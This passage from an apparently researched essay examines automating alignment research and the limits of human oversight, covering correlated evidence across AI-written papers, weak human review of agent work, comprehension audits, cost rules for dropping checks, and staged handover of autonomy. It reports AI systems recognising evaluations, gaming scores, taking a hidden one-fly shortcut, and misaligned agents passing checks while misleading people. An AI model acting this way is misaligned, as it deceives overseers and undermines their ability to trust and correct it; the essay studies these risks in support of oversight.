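| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

A company that treated the ten papers as independent would underestimate the 9.2% risk by a factor of more than ninety. Ten more papers of the same kind would reduce the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point, while a single favourable paper that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce it to 4.8%. If an experiment instead lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the risk with only the original ten papers would be 1.1%.

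Trusting each AI-written paper less doesn't protect a reader from a large volume of papers that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each favourable paper divides the odds by only 1.2 instead of 2. Ten papers then leave an estimated risk of about 14%, which is suitably cautious. But a hundred papers bring the estimate down to about one in 83 million, even though the assumption they share is as doubtful as before.

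Many behavioural tests share the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from all these tests. Anthropic plans to keep parallel lines of argument. OpenAI likewise combines fixed tests, observation during training and internal use, and audits in which AI agents search for bad behaviour. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the combination more convincing than any one method. The calculation supports this approach if the methods have different weaknesses, but a model that recognises both tests and audits would undermine two of OpenAI's three methods.

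An overlap is easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but a group of results can also be dependent in ways that don't appear even when someone compares every pair of papers. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at the same time.

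Engineers who write safety cases also have to combine uncertain claims, but their methods don't yet solve this problem. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe calculating confidence in the main conclusion by multiplying together the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. Ten claims at 95% each give about 60%. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case with more claims therefore tends to score lower, even if it is simply more thorough.

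The 60% estimate is too low if the ten claims tend to be true or false together, because the conclusion needs all of them to be true. But when ten papers all support the same claim, ignoring the correlation between them makes the estimate too high. A real assessment contains both structures, so a company can't correct for correlation by adding a fixed safety margin. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how uncertain claims depend on each other, could help. But *Assurance 2.0* applies these networks only to individual steps of reasoning, and the difficult correlations run across the whole argument.

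### How other fields recover from shared mistakes

Physicists could correct their mistaken belief in the aether because they could keep running experiments, and an experiment that contradicted the theory did no harm. Bowkis and colleagues believe that science generally makes progress more because of this kind of correction than because of good individual judgement. Correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. Carlsmith similarly points out that neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and that economists often can't run controlled experiments.

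Medicine shows the trade-off between safe tests and direct ones most clearly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for AISI's alignment team, contrasts testing a drug in a petri dish, which is safe but indirect, with giving it to a patient, which is direct but may kill the patient. Drug developers can move between these extremes in stages, for instance by running trials on a few volunteers. The table compares several fields.

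| Field | How a shared mistake can come to light | How well this protects the field |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental physics | New experiments contradict the theory | Well, because tests are usually safe and repeatable |
| Mathematics | Other mathematicians or a proof assistant check the proof | Well |
| Drug development | Patients in a trial get worse or don't improve | Fairly well, though a failed trial can harm people |
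| Psychology and economics | Studies fail to replicate, or predictions fail | Less well, because many claims are hard to test |
| Philosophy and long-range forecasting | Mostly through argument | Poorly, since a clear answer rarely arrives in time |
| Making AI more capable | Benchmark scores or profits don't improve | Well, because a company can usually try again |
| Making very advanced AI safe | A deployed model causes harm | Poorly, because the harm could be catastrophic |

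The last two rows show why capabilities could progress faster than alignment, even with the same agents working on both. A training method that doesn't work wastes money and time, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Alignment research does get useful feedback on current models, which often reveal bad intentions in their reasoning and can't yet do the worst kinds of damage. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who posts as rohinmshah, would build on this by forecasting new capabilities and risks for some time ahead, addressing them, and then repeating the process. He accepts that at some point a method must carry over from AI systems that couldn't take control to systems that could, but he considers that gap much smaller than the one between current and superintelligent models.

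If he is right, the company has to extrapolate much less from the previous model to the next, and evidence from the previous model should be far more relevant. The company still has to judge whether that evidence supports the extrapolation. Ten papers that share a mistaken assumption about the next model would look equally convincing however similar the two models are.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

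Carlsmith agrees that people may be unable to evaluate some alignment research, but he points out that they can also draw on evidence beyond the research itself. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes him as an Anthropic researcher who works on Claude's "constitution", so he is now an insider at one of the companies that would do this research.

He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed the book. Most real judgements use both. A manager's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee hid on purpose. If the manager also has good reason to think the employee is honest, the review may be enough.

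For an AI agent, evidence about the process could come from its internal activity or from experiments on how its behaviour generalises. For example, suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers could train an agent only on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result would be some evidence that an agent trained on problems people can check will also do well at level 3.

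This is a serious reply because Bowkis and colleagues assume that agents aren't scheming, and Carlsmith thinks such experiments can be extremely powerful under that assumption. An agent that isn't scheming has no reason to behave well at level 2 to mislead people about level 3. The experiments also don't require anyone to understand the level 3 answers.

However, they don't entirely avoid the central problem. Somebody still has to decide whether the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2, which is another judgement about what an indirect measurement shows. Physics problems with known answers may also be a poor guide to questions on which the human ratings were wrong. Even if an agent trained on correct answers generalises well, one trained on a consistent human mistake might generalise the mistake.

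Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people, including people more competent than their employer. Employers often can't fully assess an expert's work, and they risk hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. He thinks this risk is more severe with AI but not different in kind. Someone replying in the same thread imagines hiring ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking 50 times as fast as everyone else. Such copies would also tend to overlook the same mistakes.

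### Starting with research that experiments can test

Carlsmith's plan also depends on the order in which people automate research. He separates work that improves a number, such as a benchmark score, from what he calls normal science, where experiments or mathematics can test an idea. Conceptual research has neither check when people need to evaluate it, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. He would automate testable alignment research first and use huge amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

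He proposes some concrete experiments. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help allows people to find them. They could also build a simple simulated civilisation, ask AI systems to forecast its future, and then run the simulation to see which forecasts were right.

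These experiments would provide the safe, repeated feedback that alignment otherwise lacks. They would also show which oversight methods fail before anyone relied on them for an important decision. But a method that works for string theory might not work for questions about an advanced AI system's intentions. Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments are harder to run in the domains most like conceptual alignment research, because there is less agreement about what counts as a right answer or good work.

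The plan doesn't remove the problem of the ten papers either. Carlsmith says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that building a first AI researcher as good as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If so, people could perhaps write that first safety case without much AI help. This is where he differs most from Bowkis and colleagues, who worry more as the amount of evidence grows. The plan starts with a huge amount of automated empirical research, which will produce a lot of evidence.

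### Letting a benchmark decide

In Anthropic's benchmark study, which also addresses the argument, Chen and colleagues chose failures such as deception and sycophancy partly because researchers could test whether a repair worked instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion.

This is a good answer for individual repairs. If an agent writes a persuasive paper about a method that doesn't work, the method still gets a low score, so reviewers don't have to find the flaw and the agent gains nothing by making the paper more convincing.

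But concluding that the repaired model is safe still requires judging how well the benchmarks predict its behaviour in other situations. All the tests might also share a weakness. In its summary of the work by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and contrasts this with common failures that researchers can already quantify. A model could pass a test for every known failure and still have one that nobody has thought of.

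The benchmark study therefore shows that agents can do a useful part of alignment research without depending on flawed human judgement at each step, though it doesn't show how large that part is.

### Remedies that still need work

Because human judgement is part of the problem, Bowkis and colleagues don't conclude that people should do all alignment research themselves. They want agents that perform reliably on tasks that people judge badly, and they see two main ways to train such agents.

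One approach is to train an agent on a task people can score and rely on the ability carrying over to tasks that are harder to score. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only what scores well on them. Researchers also can't confirm that the ability has carried over unless they can recognise a good new test. To rely on this approach, they would need either a much better theory of how AI systems generalise or a better way to judge the final work.

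Some people expect that training on more tasks with checkable answers will eventually solve this, and they can point to models that already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing, though fuzzy, is easy for people to judge, so developers could train for it directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where human approval is misleading.

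The other approach is scalable oversight, which can involve breaking a difficult judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions would still be hard. For example, experts could well disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to the next real model. Breaking the task up helps only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, and nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

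Combining the answers is another problem. In the usual form of debate, a claim depends on a chain of deductive steps, and if every step is correct, so is the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may be correlated, and existing methods have no satisfactory rule for doing this. According to AISI, earlier studies of debate with people found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Theoretical work on a newer version, called prover-estimator debate, identifies when the problem of hidden flaws can be avoided, but AISI's agenda lists testing it with people as future work.

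Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to capture its lessons. To score them, researchers would give a second agent only the new studies and measure how well it could predict the original papers' conclusions. People could then read a handful of studies instead of thousands, and would have fewer correlations to work out.

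The score rewards a summary for matching the original conclusions whether or not they are true, so if a thousand papers share a false assumption, a perfect condensed version will repeat it. The method could still make the assumption easier for a person to notice, but that would need testing. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers would also reduce the reading, but people would have to trust its choice.

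Testing these remedies requires questions that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can settle but other people can't, or research completed after a model's training data ends. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also ask agents to forecast groups of related events, which would show directly whether the agents account for correlation. Good results would justify more trust in the remedies, but someone would still have to judge whether they also work on questions that nobody can answer.

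## How well do people oversee AI research?

Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that even a careful reviewer would approve. Many reviewers have too much to read to be that careful. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI supervisor should therefore compare it with the human review that would actually take place, not with an ideal reviewer who reads everything.

Whether a person or an AI checker catches more errors depends on how much each reads as well as how good each is at spotting errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the work she reads but has time for only 40% of it. If she picks that work at random, she catches 0.9 × 0.4, or 36% of all errors. An AI checker that reads everything and catches 60% would beat her. But if the 40% she picks contains 80% of the errors, she catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and beats the AI. So far, field studies have produced much better measurements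 of how much people review than of how many errors they catch.

### A laboratory that tests agents on its own work

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there turn ordinary laboratory tasks into tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

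One task used data from videos of fruit flies, recorded while a small light went on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speed, then averaging across the group. Its final figures fell within the accepted range. The team reviewed the agent's steps and only then found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. The answer was right only because that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, and the same method could easily fail on other flies.

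Checking only an AI system's output can miss problems, but checking its steps takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east among those where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Watching an agent while it works adds time pressure. In another task, an agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. But he noted that such a plot can hide an indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that carelessly passes data between them can shift every label by one frame. If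 each step and swing lasted ten frames, one label in ten would be wrong, and the plot would still look plausible.

The team didn't watch its agents continuously, so the example shows what a person would need to look for but not how often people notice it in time.

People can also prevent errors by giving an agent better instructions before it starts. The team disagreed about how detailed these should be. Short instructions leave more of the method to the agent, which may choose badly, while long ones require the scientist to do much of the thinking in advance, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short version, but the long version cost more to run.

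The study reports no error rates, and it covers a team whose job was to find out where agents fail. Unlike a researcher who just wants a result, the team had expected answers to compare with and a reason to look closely. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda, reports that its author and other researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents and don't notice when the agents game their scores. This is only a self-report, but it concerns people who use agents for their own research.

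### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Software companies keep better records of review than laboratories do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

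The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The table's figures are approximate because they come from applying the percentages that He and colleagues report to this growth. AI review overlaps with the other rows because a person and an AI often reviewed the same change.

| Pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
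| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining changes without reading them closely. An approval without comment doesn't prove neglect, though, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

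Other measures of attention seem more reassuring. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than human ones, though agents' requests merged faster on average. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell as output grew in leading open-source AI projects. These findings are compatible if changes have become larger and more numerous, but none of them measures whether reviewers understood the code.

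### What a flat revert rate can hide

Quality at the company didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, called reverts, fell slightly. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, a change He and colleagues call essentially flat. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, though, because lenient reviewers merge more.

The revert rate is better evidence. If only human reviewers had been keeping many badly broken changes out of the product, reverts should have jumped when human review declined. They didn't, perhaps because people had never caught many such faults, because the AI reviewers caught them instead, or because the new code contained fewer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

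Reverts are also a coarse measure. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, review stops 20, and developers later revert 5 of the 20 that get through. The revert rate is about 0.5%. If review weakens and stops only 10, then 30 get through, and at the same rate developers revert 7 or 8 of them. Users would be exposed to 50% more defects, but the revert rate would rise by only about 0.25 percentage points. That is about as large as the statistical error in He and colleagues' estimate of how adopting AI affects reverts, so their study could easily fail to detect it.

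Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. By the end, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests on the same estimate. He et al. had no records showing whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones, but they found that developers weren't especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. They see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower or hidden harm.

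In research, a flat revert rate would mean even less. People tend to report broken software, but an average taken from one fly causes no obvious failure, so a paper based on it could go uncorrected for years.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight needs, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer." Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two works aren't fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, and that people who no longer do the underlying work get out of practice and so notice fewer errors. Like Bowkis and colleagues, they also warn that agents trained on people's approval may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

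They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In their summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared for the rare and difficult cases where they are needed. In the fly laboratory, a scientist who had labelled hundreds of leg movements herself might sense that something was off by a frame, but one who had only approved an agent's labels probably wouldn't.

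The best evidence is about learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which is a large part of a reviewer's work. On average, they weren't significantly more efficient. In a study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays and felt less ownership of them.

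These experiments show that people can fail to acquire a skill or engage less with a task, but not that an experienced scientist loses the ability to spot a bad experiment after a year of supervising agents. The participants also used AI to do a task rather than overseeing an agent. The last step, in which weak approval trains agents to exploit it, is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential."

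The silent approvals at the software company fit the argument, but the doubling of each reviewer's workload could explain them without any loss of skill. A company can fix overload by giving reviewers less to read, but restoring a lost skill takes practice. Testing experienced reviewers on a light workload containing known errors, before they start working with agents and again a year later, could show whether they had lost skill.

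People may adapt to supervising research agents, as they learned to judge what search engines gave them, but nobody has yet measured how fast. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are different because a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent takes many actions in a row that the user has to track. They add that agents change faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt more slowly than they did to search engines.

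### What a signature is worth

A company can have a person approve every result without anyone checking the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of work led by Claude requires a person to supervise and approve the output but not to understand it. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The next reader cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one. Suppose 10 of every 100 results contain a serious error. A careful reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 and approves the other 93 results, of which about 3% are wrong. If a careless reviewer approves all 100, 10% of the approved results are wrong. A colleague who sees only the approval may assume the review was careful and decide not to check the result again. A careless approval is then worse than none, because the colleague would have been cautious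 about an unapproved result.

It can also be unfair to the person who signs. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system's failures without having had much power to prevent them. Scientific publishing could easily put researchers in this position because, as the Kempner Institute notes, journals and preprint servers hold authors responsible for everything in a paper, however much of it AI generated. Such a rule may still do some good. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But a reviewer who feels accountable may still lack the time or the access to data needed to check the work.

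A useful handover from an agent to a person therefore has to specify what the person should verify, what evidence they will get, and how anyone will know whether they are good at verifying it. In the invented sycophancy study, a supervisor agent might ask an engineer to accept that the flip rate fell from 40% to 5%. The table compares a bare version of that request with a better one.

| | A bare request | A specified handover |
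|---|---|---|
| What to verify | "Please approve the results" | Whether the test covers valid corrections as well as wrong objections, and whether the scores match the conversations |
| What the engineer sees | A one-page summary | 30 randomly chosen conversations, the number of training methods tried, and any objections from AI reviewers |
| What remains unchecked | Not stated | No person has read the training code |
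| What the engineer can do | Approve or reject | Order another test, ask a specialist or stop the project |
| How the company tracks accuracy | It counts approvals | It plants known errors in some handovers and records which approved results later fail |

The specified handover directs the engineer's attention to the weak point of the test, but only if somebody knows in advance where that is. An agent that overlooked the weak point when designing the test won't mention it in the handover, so the engineer also needs time to look at things the handover doesn't list.

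Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result before others rely on it. They also want the time spent on this oversight to count as part of the job.

### Do the proposed aids help people find errors?

Existing dashboards help people deal with the volume of AI-written research. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents one for examining many papers at once. It was tested on 103 papers from FARS, an automated system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours of continuous operation, or roughly one every two and a half hours. The dashboard's charts show which weaknesses occur together, how topics change over time and which fields get the lowest scores. For example, low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with earlier methods and too little statistical testing, a pattern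 that someone reading one paper at a time could easily miss.

The dashboard also plots novelty against impact to suggest which papers a person should read first. Both measures are weaker than their names imply. Novelty is the average of 1/f over a paper's keywords, where f is how often each keyword occurs in the collection. A paper whose three keywords occur once, twice and four times scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Unusual keywords can therefore make an unoriginal paper look original. Impact is just the score from an automated reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found that one such reviewer recommended accepting both of the papers their experts rejected. If the automated reviewer misses a flaw, none of the charts will show it, and a high score may even make the paper look like a promising discovery.

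Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and reviews may compound, and that domain experts haven't yet evaluated the system. The system may well save people time, but there is no evidence yet that people find more errors with it.

Other aids try to keep the reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues list dozens, including these:

- Reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement.
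- The organisation plants known errors and gives reviewers who miss them a break or more training.
- Software tracks whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much.
- Experts regularly do some of the work without AI, to stay in practice.
- Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them.

Many of these aids come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues present no trial of them with people who supervise research agents. They also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know the software times them can leave a page open without reading it. There is some evidence that people dislike tools that stop them from relying too much on AI, so users may switch off the most effective aids first.

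Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for up to, say, 90 minutes, much like an oral exam. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. At least one member must be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process. The standard is lower for the findings and their analysis, and nobody has to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior. If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

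A company wouldn't need many audits to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a quarter of projects failing, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. With one in twenty, it takes 90.

Such an audit would probably have exposed the one-fly shortcut, because a scientist who had only compared the output with the expected range couldn't have explained how the agent computed the average. But people can fully understand an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The lower standard for analysing results is also an odd choice for research, where interpretation is often the part most likely to be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues report no trial showing that teams that pass the audit have fewer errors in their work.

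Queen and colleagues' experiment with audit agents is still the strongest evidence that any aid improves detection. The agents are AI systems, but people gave the verdicts.

### Why weak human review isn't a case for AI alone

If people approve half of all changes without comment, a company might consider letting AI do the reviewing. Near the end of the study, the software company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. The flat revert rate is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to do the same. But He and colleagues didn't compare human and AI reviewers on the same changes, and reverts don't reveal the kind of faults that matter most in research.

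The reasons human review is weak also suggest other remedies. If reviewers have too much to read, agents could produce less, or someone could select what deserves attention. If reviewers see only a summary, they could get the underlying data. An AI reviewer wouldn't solve this second problem by itself, because no reviewer, human or AI, can find the one-fly shortcut in a summary that omits it.

To show that AI alone does better, someone would have to plant the same errors, including errors of method, in the same research records and compare an AI reviewer, a person with a realistic workload, and a person with AI help. Queen and colleagues tested auditors with and without a scientist, but in separate experiments. Their results make a good case for giving reviewers AI help, but don't show how removing the scientist would change the number of missed errors.

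## When could human steering be withdrawn?

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that an AI reviewer alone missed ten more errors in every hundred than a scientist with AI help. A laboratory still couldn't tell whether to keep the scientist, because ten extra misses do little harm if they concern which crashed job to restart, but a lot if they concern what the study measures. The laboratory would therefore have to decide separately for each kind of choice in a project, and a person might stop approving individual experiments long before she stops approving conclusions.

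There is also a formal argument for delegating decisions case by case. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision to an AI system requires near-perfect alignment between its values and the person's, even if both face the same range of problems. Someone who delegates selectively can keep the decisions on which a difference in values would do the most damage.

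### When a human check pays for itself

On cost alone, a laboratory should drop a person's check if

error rate × extra share missed × harm per missed error < cost of the check

Suppose 5% of results contain an error before review, and AI alone misses 10 percentage points more of those errors than AI with a human reviewer. The reviewer then catches one extra error in every 200 results (0.05 × 0.10). At $100 per review, each extra error caught costs the laboratory $20,000, so human review pays for itself only if a missed error does more than $20,000 of harm.

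This limit can vary a lot within one project, as these invented figures for the sycophancy study show.

| Decision | Error rate | Extra share missed without a person | Cost of the check | Harm per error above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to restart a crashed run | 5% | 2 points | $50 | $50,000 |
| Which test questions to use | 5% | 10 points | $100 | $20,000 |
| How to measure success | 10% | 40 points | $200 | $5,000 |

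The engineer can stop approving restarts, since a wrong one might waste $1,000 of computing. She should keep checking the measure, even though that is the most expensive of the three checks, because a wrong measure could put a stubborn chatbot in front of customers. That would probably cost far more than $5,000.

The delay a check causes, and whatever else the reviewer could have examined in that time, should count against keeping it. The extra share of errors that would be missed without the check is harder to estimate, because studies of human review so far don't provide that figure. If the reviewer approves everything, or overturns correct verdicts as often as wrong ones, that share can be zero, and the check protects nobody, however much harm an error would do.

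The rule works by averaging over many decisions. In the first example, dropping the review for 1,000 results saves $100,000 and lets through about five more errors. If each does $15,000 of harm, the laboratory loses $75,000 and still gains $25,000 overall. But this assumes that the laboratory survives all five errors and keeps collecting the savings. If one error could lead to the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall, the laboratory may have no later savings to offset the loss, and no chance to learn from the mistake and restore the review.

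The rule also needs a figure for the harm. If nobody can put an upper limit on it, no saving is certain to exceed the expected loss. Assuming a figure doesn't help much. Suppose an error would do a trillion dollars of harm. If dropping the check adds a one-in-a-million chance of such an error, the expected loss is $1 million per decision. If it adds a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected loss is $1,000. No laboratory could tell these two chances apart by observation, so the answer would depend on a guess.

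The rule therefore can't justify dropping a check where harm is irreversible or has no known limit. A laboratory can sometimes limit the harm. If an agent works in a sandbox without internet access, on models that nobody will deploy without a separate review, its routine mistakes can't do much damage, and the rule applies to them as long as the sandbox holds.

### What a track record can prove

A laboratory might instead point to a record of good work, such as months in which a person checked everything the agents did and never found an error that the AI reviewers had missed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean cases, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound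 to about 1.6%.

Such evidence can be very expensive. If a check costs $100 and an error does $20,000 of harm, the laboratory has to show that dropping the check would let an extra error through in fewer than one case in 200. That takes 600 clean audits, which at $100 each cost $60,000, three times the harm of one error. If an audit costs as much as the check it might replace, the total is always three times the harm, because the number of audits needed rises in proportion to the harm. For an error that costs $1 million, the laboratory would need 30,000 clean audits, costing $3 million. Few projects produce that many comparable results, so for expensive mistakes some of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests with planted errors.

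The bound also applies only to work that resembles the audited work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small vending machine business. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system then lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Even with an AI supervisor, the system's record at Anthropic predicted its performance at the Journal poorly.

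A large number of cases can also provide less evidence than it seems to. Suppose 300 experiments come from ten projects, and all the experiments in a project use the same measure of success. The laboratory then has only ten independent cases for detecting errors in the choice of measure. If it finds no such errors in those ten, the upper bound on their rate is still about 26%.

Audits miss errors too. If an audit finds only half of them, the bound from 300 clean cases doubles to 2%. The bound can't be calculated without knowing what share of errors the audit finds. That share is usually unknown on hard-to-supervise tasks, where the auditor may accept the same mistake as everyone else.

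An agent with bad aims could have a perfect record. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a designer who doesn't know whether an AI adviser is aligned, so compares its predictions with established data. For example, doctors might already know that a heart procedure works better for patients under 40, and could check that the AI agrees. According to the paper, a misaligned system can pass such checks and still mislead people with harmful recommendations on questions the data doesn't settle. These are often the questions people most want help with.

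The record also stops growing once people stop checking, unless they keep auditing a sample. A project that produces 200 results a month and audits a random 5% of them checks ten a month, so it needs two and a half years to reach 300 audits. By then the company will probably have replaced the model several times, and it will have to judge how much of the old record applies to the current model.

### What four proposals would require

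The most familiar proposal is to let agents earn autonomy by performance, much as new employees do. An agent starts with few permissions, and the organisation that runs it adds more as its record improves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's version of this for whole models, in which a model needs one safety review to move from sandboxed research to practical use by employees and another to reach the public. In the research stage, when the company is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Promoting systems in stages limits the damage from a bad promotion, but each promotion also gives the system work unlike anything in its record.

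In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Clymer sets two conditions for a handover from people to AI agents. The agents must be more capable than the people they would replace at everything the task requires. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning that they will stay as safe as they appeared in tests. Developers could check capability by working with the agents for months, or by leaving recent research out of their training data and asking them to rediscover it. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish, since an agent that only pretends to be safe would pass the same tests. He also argues that human oversight isn't automatically safer, because human overseers make mistakes and may leak secrets.

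In one variant, the developer asks an AI adviser whether to hand over. *Safety Cases* (2024), which Clymer co-wrote, calls this a deference argument. The argument holds only if the adviser's judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers and the adviser can be trusted to use it consistently. According to *Safety Cases*, competence should be easy to verify by watching the adviser at work. That is plausible for forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, but less so for judgements about safety that nobody can yet test.

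*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves much of the decision to the agent, one step at a time. At each step, the agent acts or asks, while the person trusts or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks while the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person is no worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both of them the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing.

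The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid, where the agent had learned a route before they put lava on it. The penalty was 50 points for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. By the break-even rule, ignoring any delay, a joint check was worthwhile wherever the risk of lava was above 0.4%. The simulated overseer could avoid lava but didn't know the way to the goal. During training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both players ended up intervening about 28% of the time. A more realistic test used 144 scenarios with everyday tools. In one, a user tells an assistant to place a trade without giving the amount. Two language models learned when to ask and when to oversee, but one of them played the human, so the test doesn't show how real people would behave.

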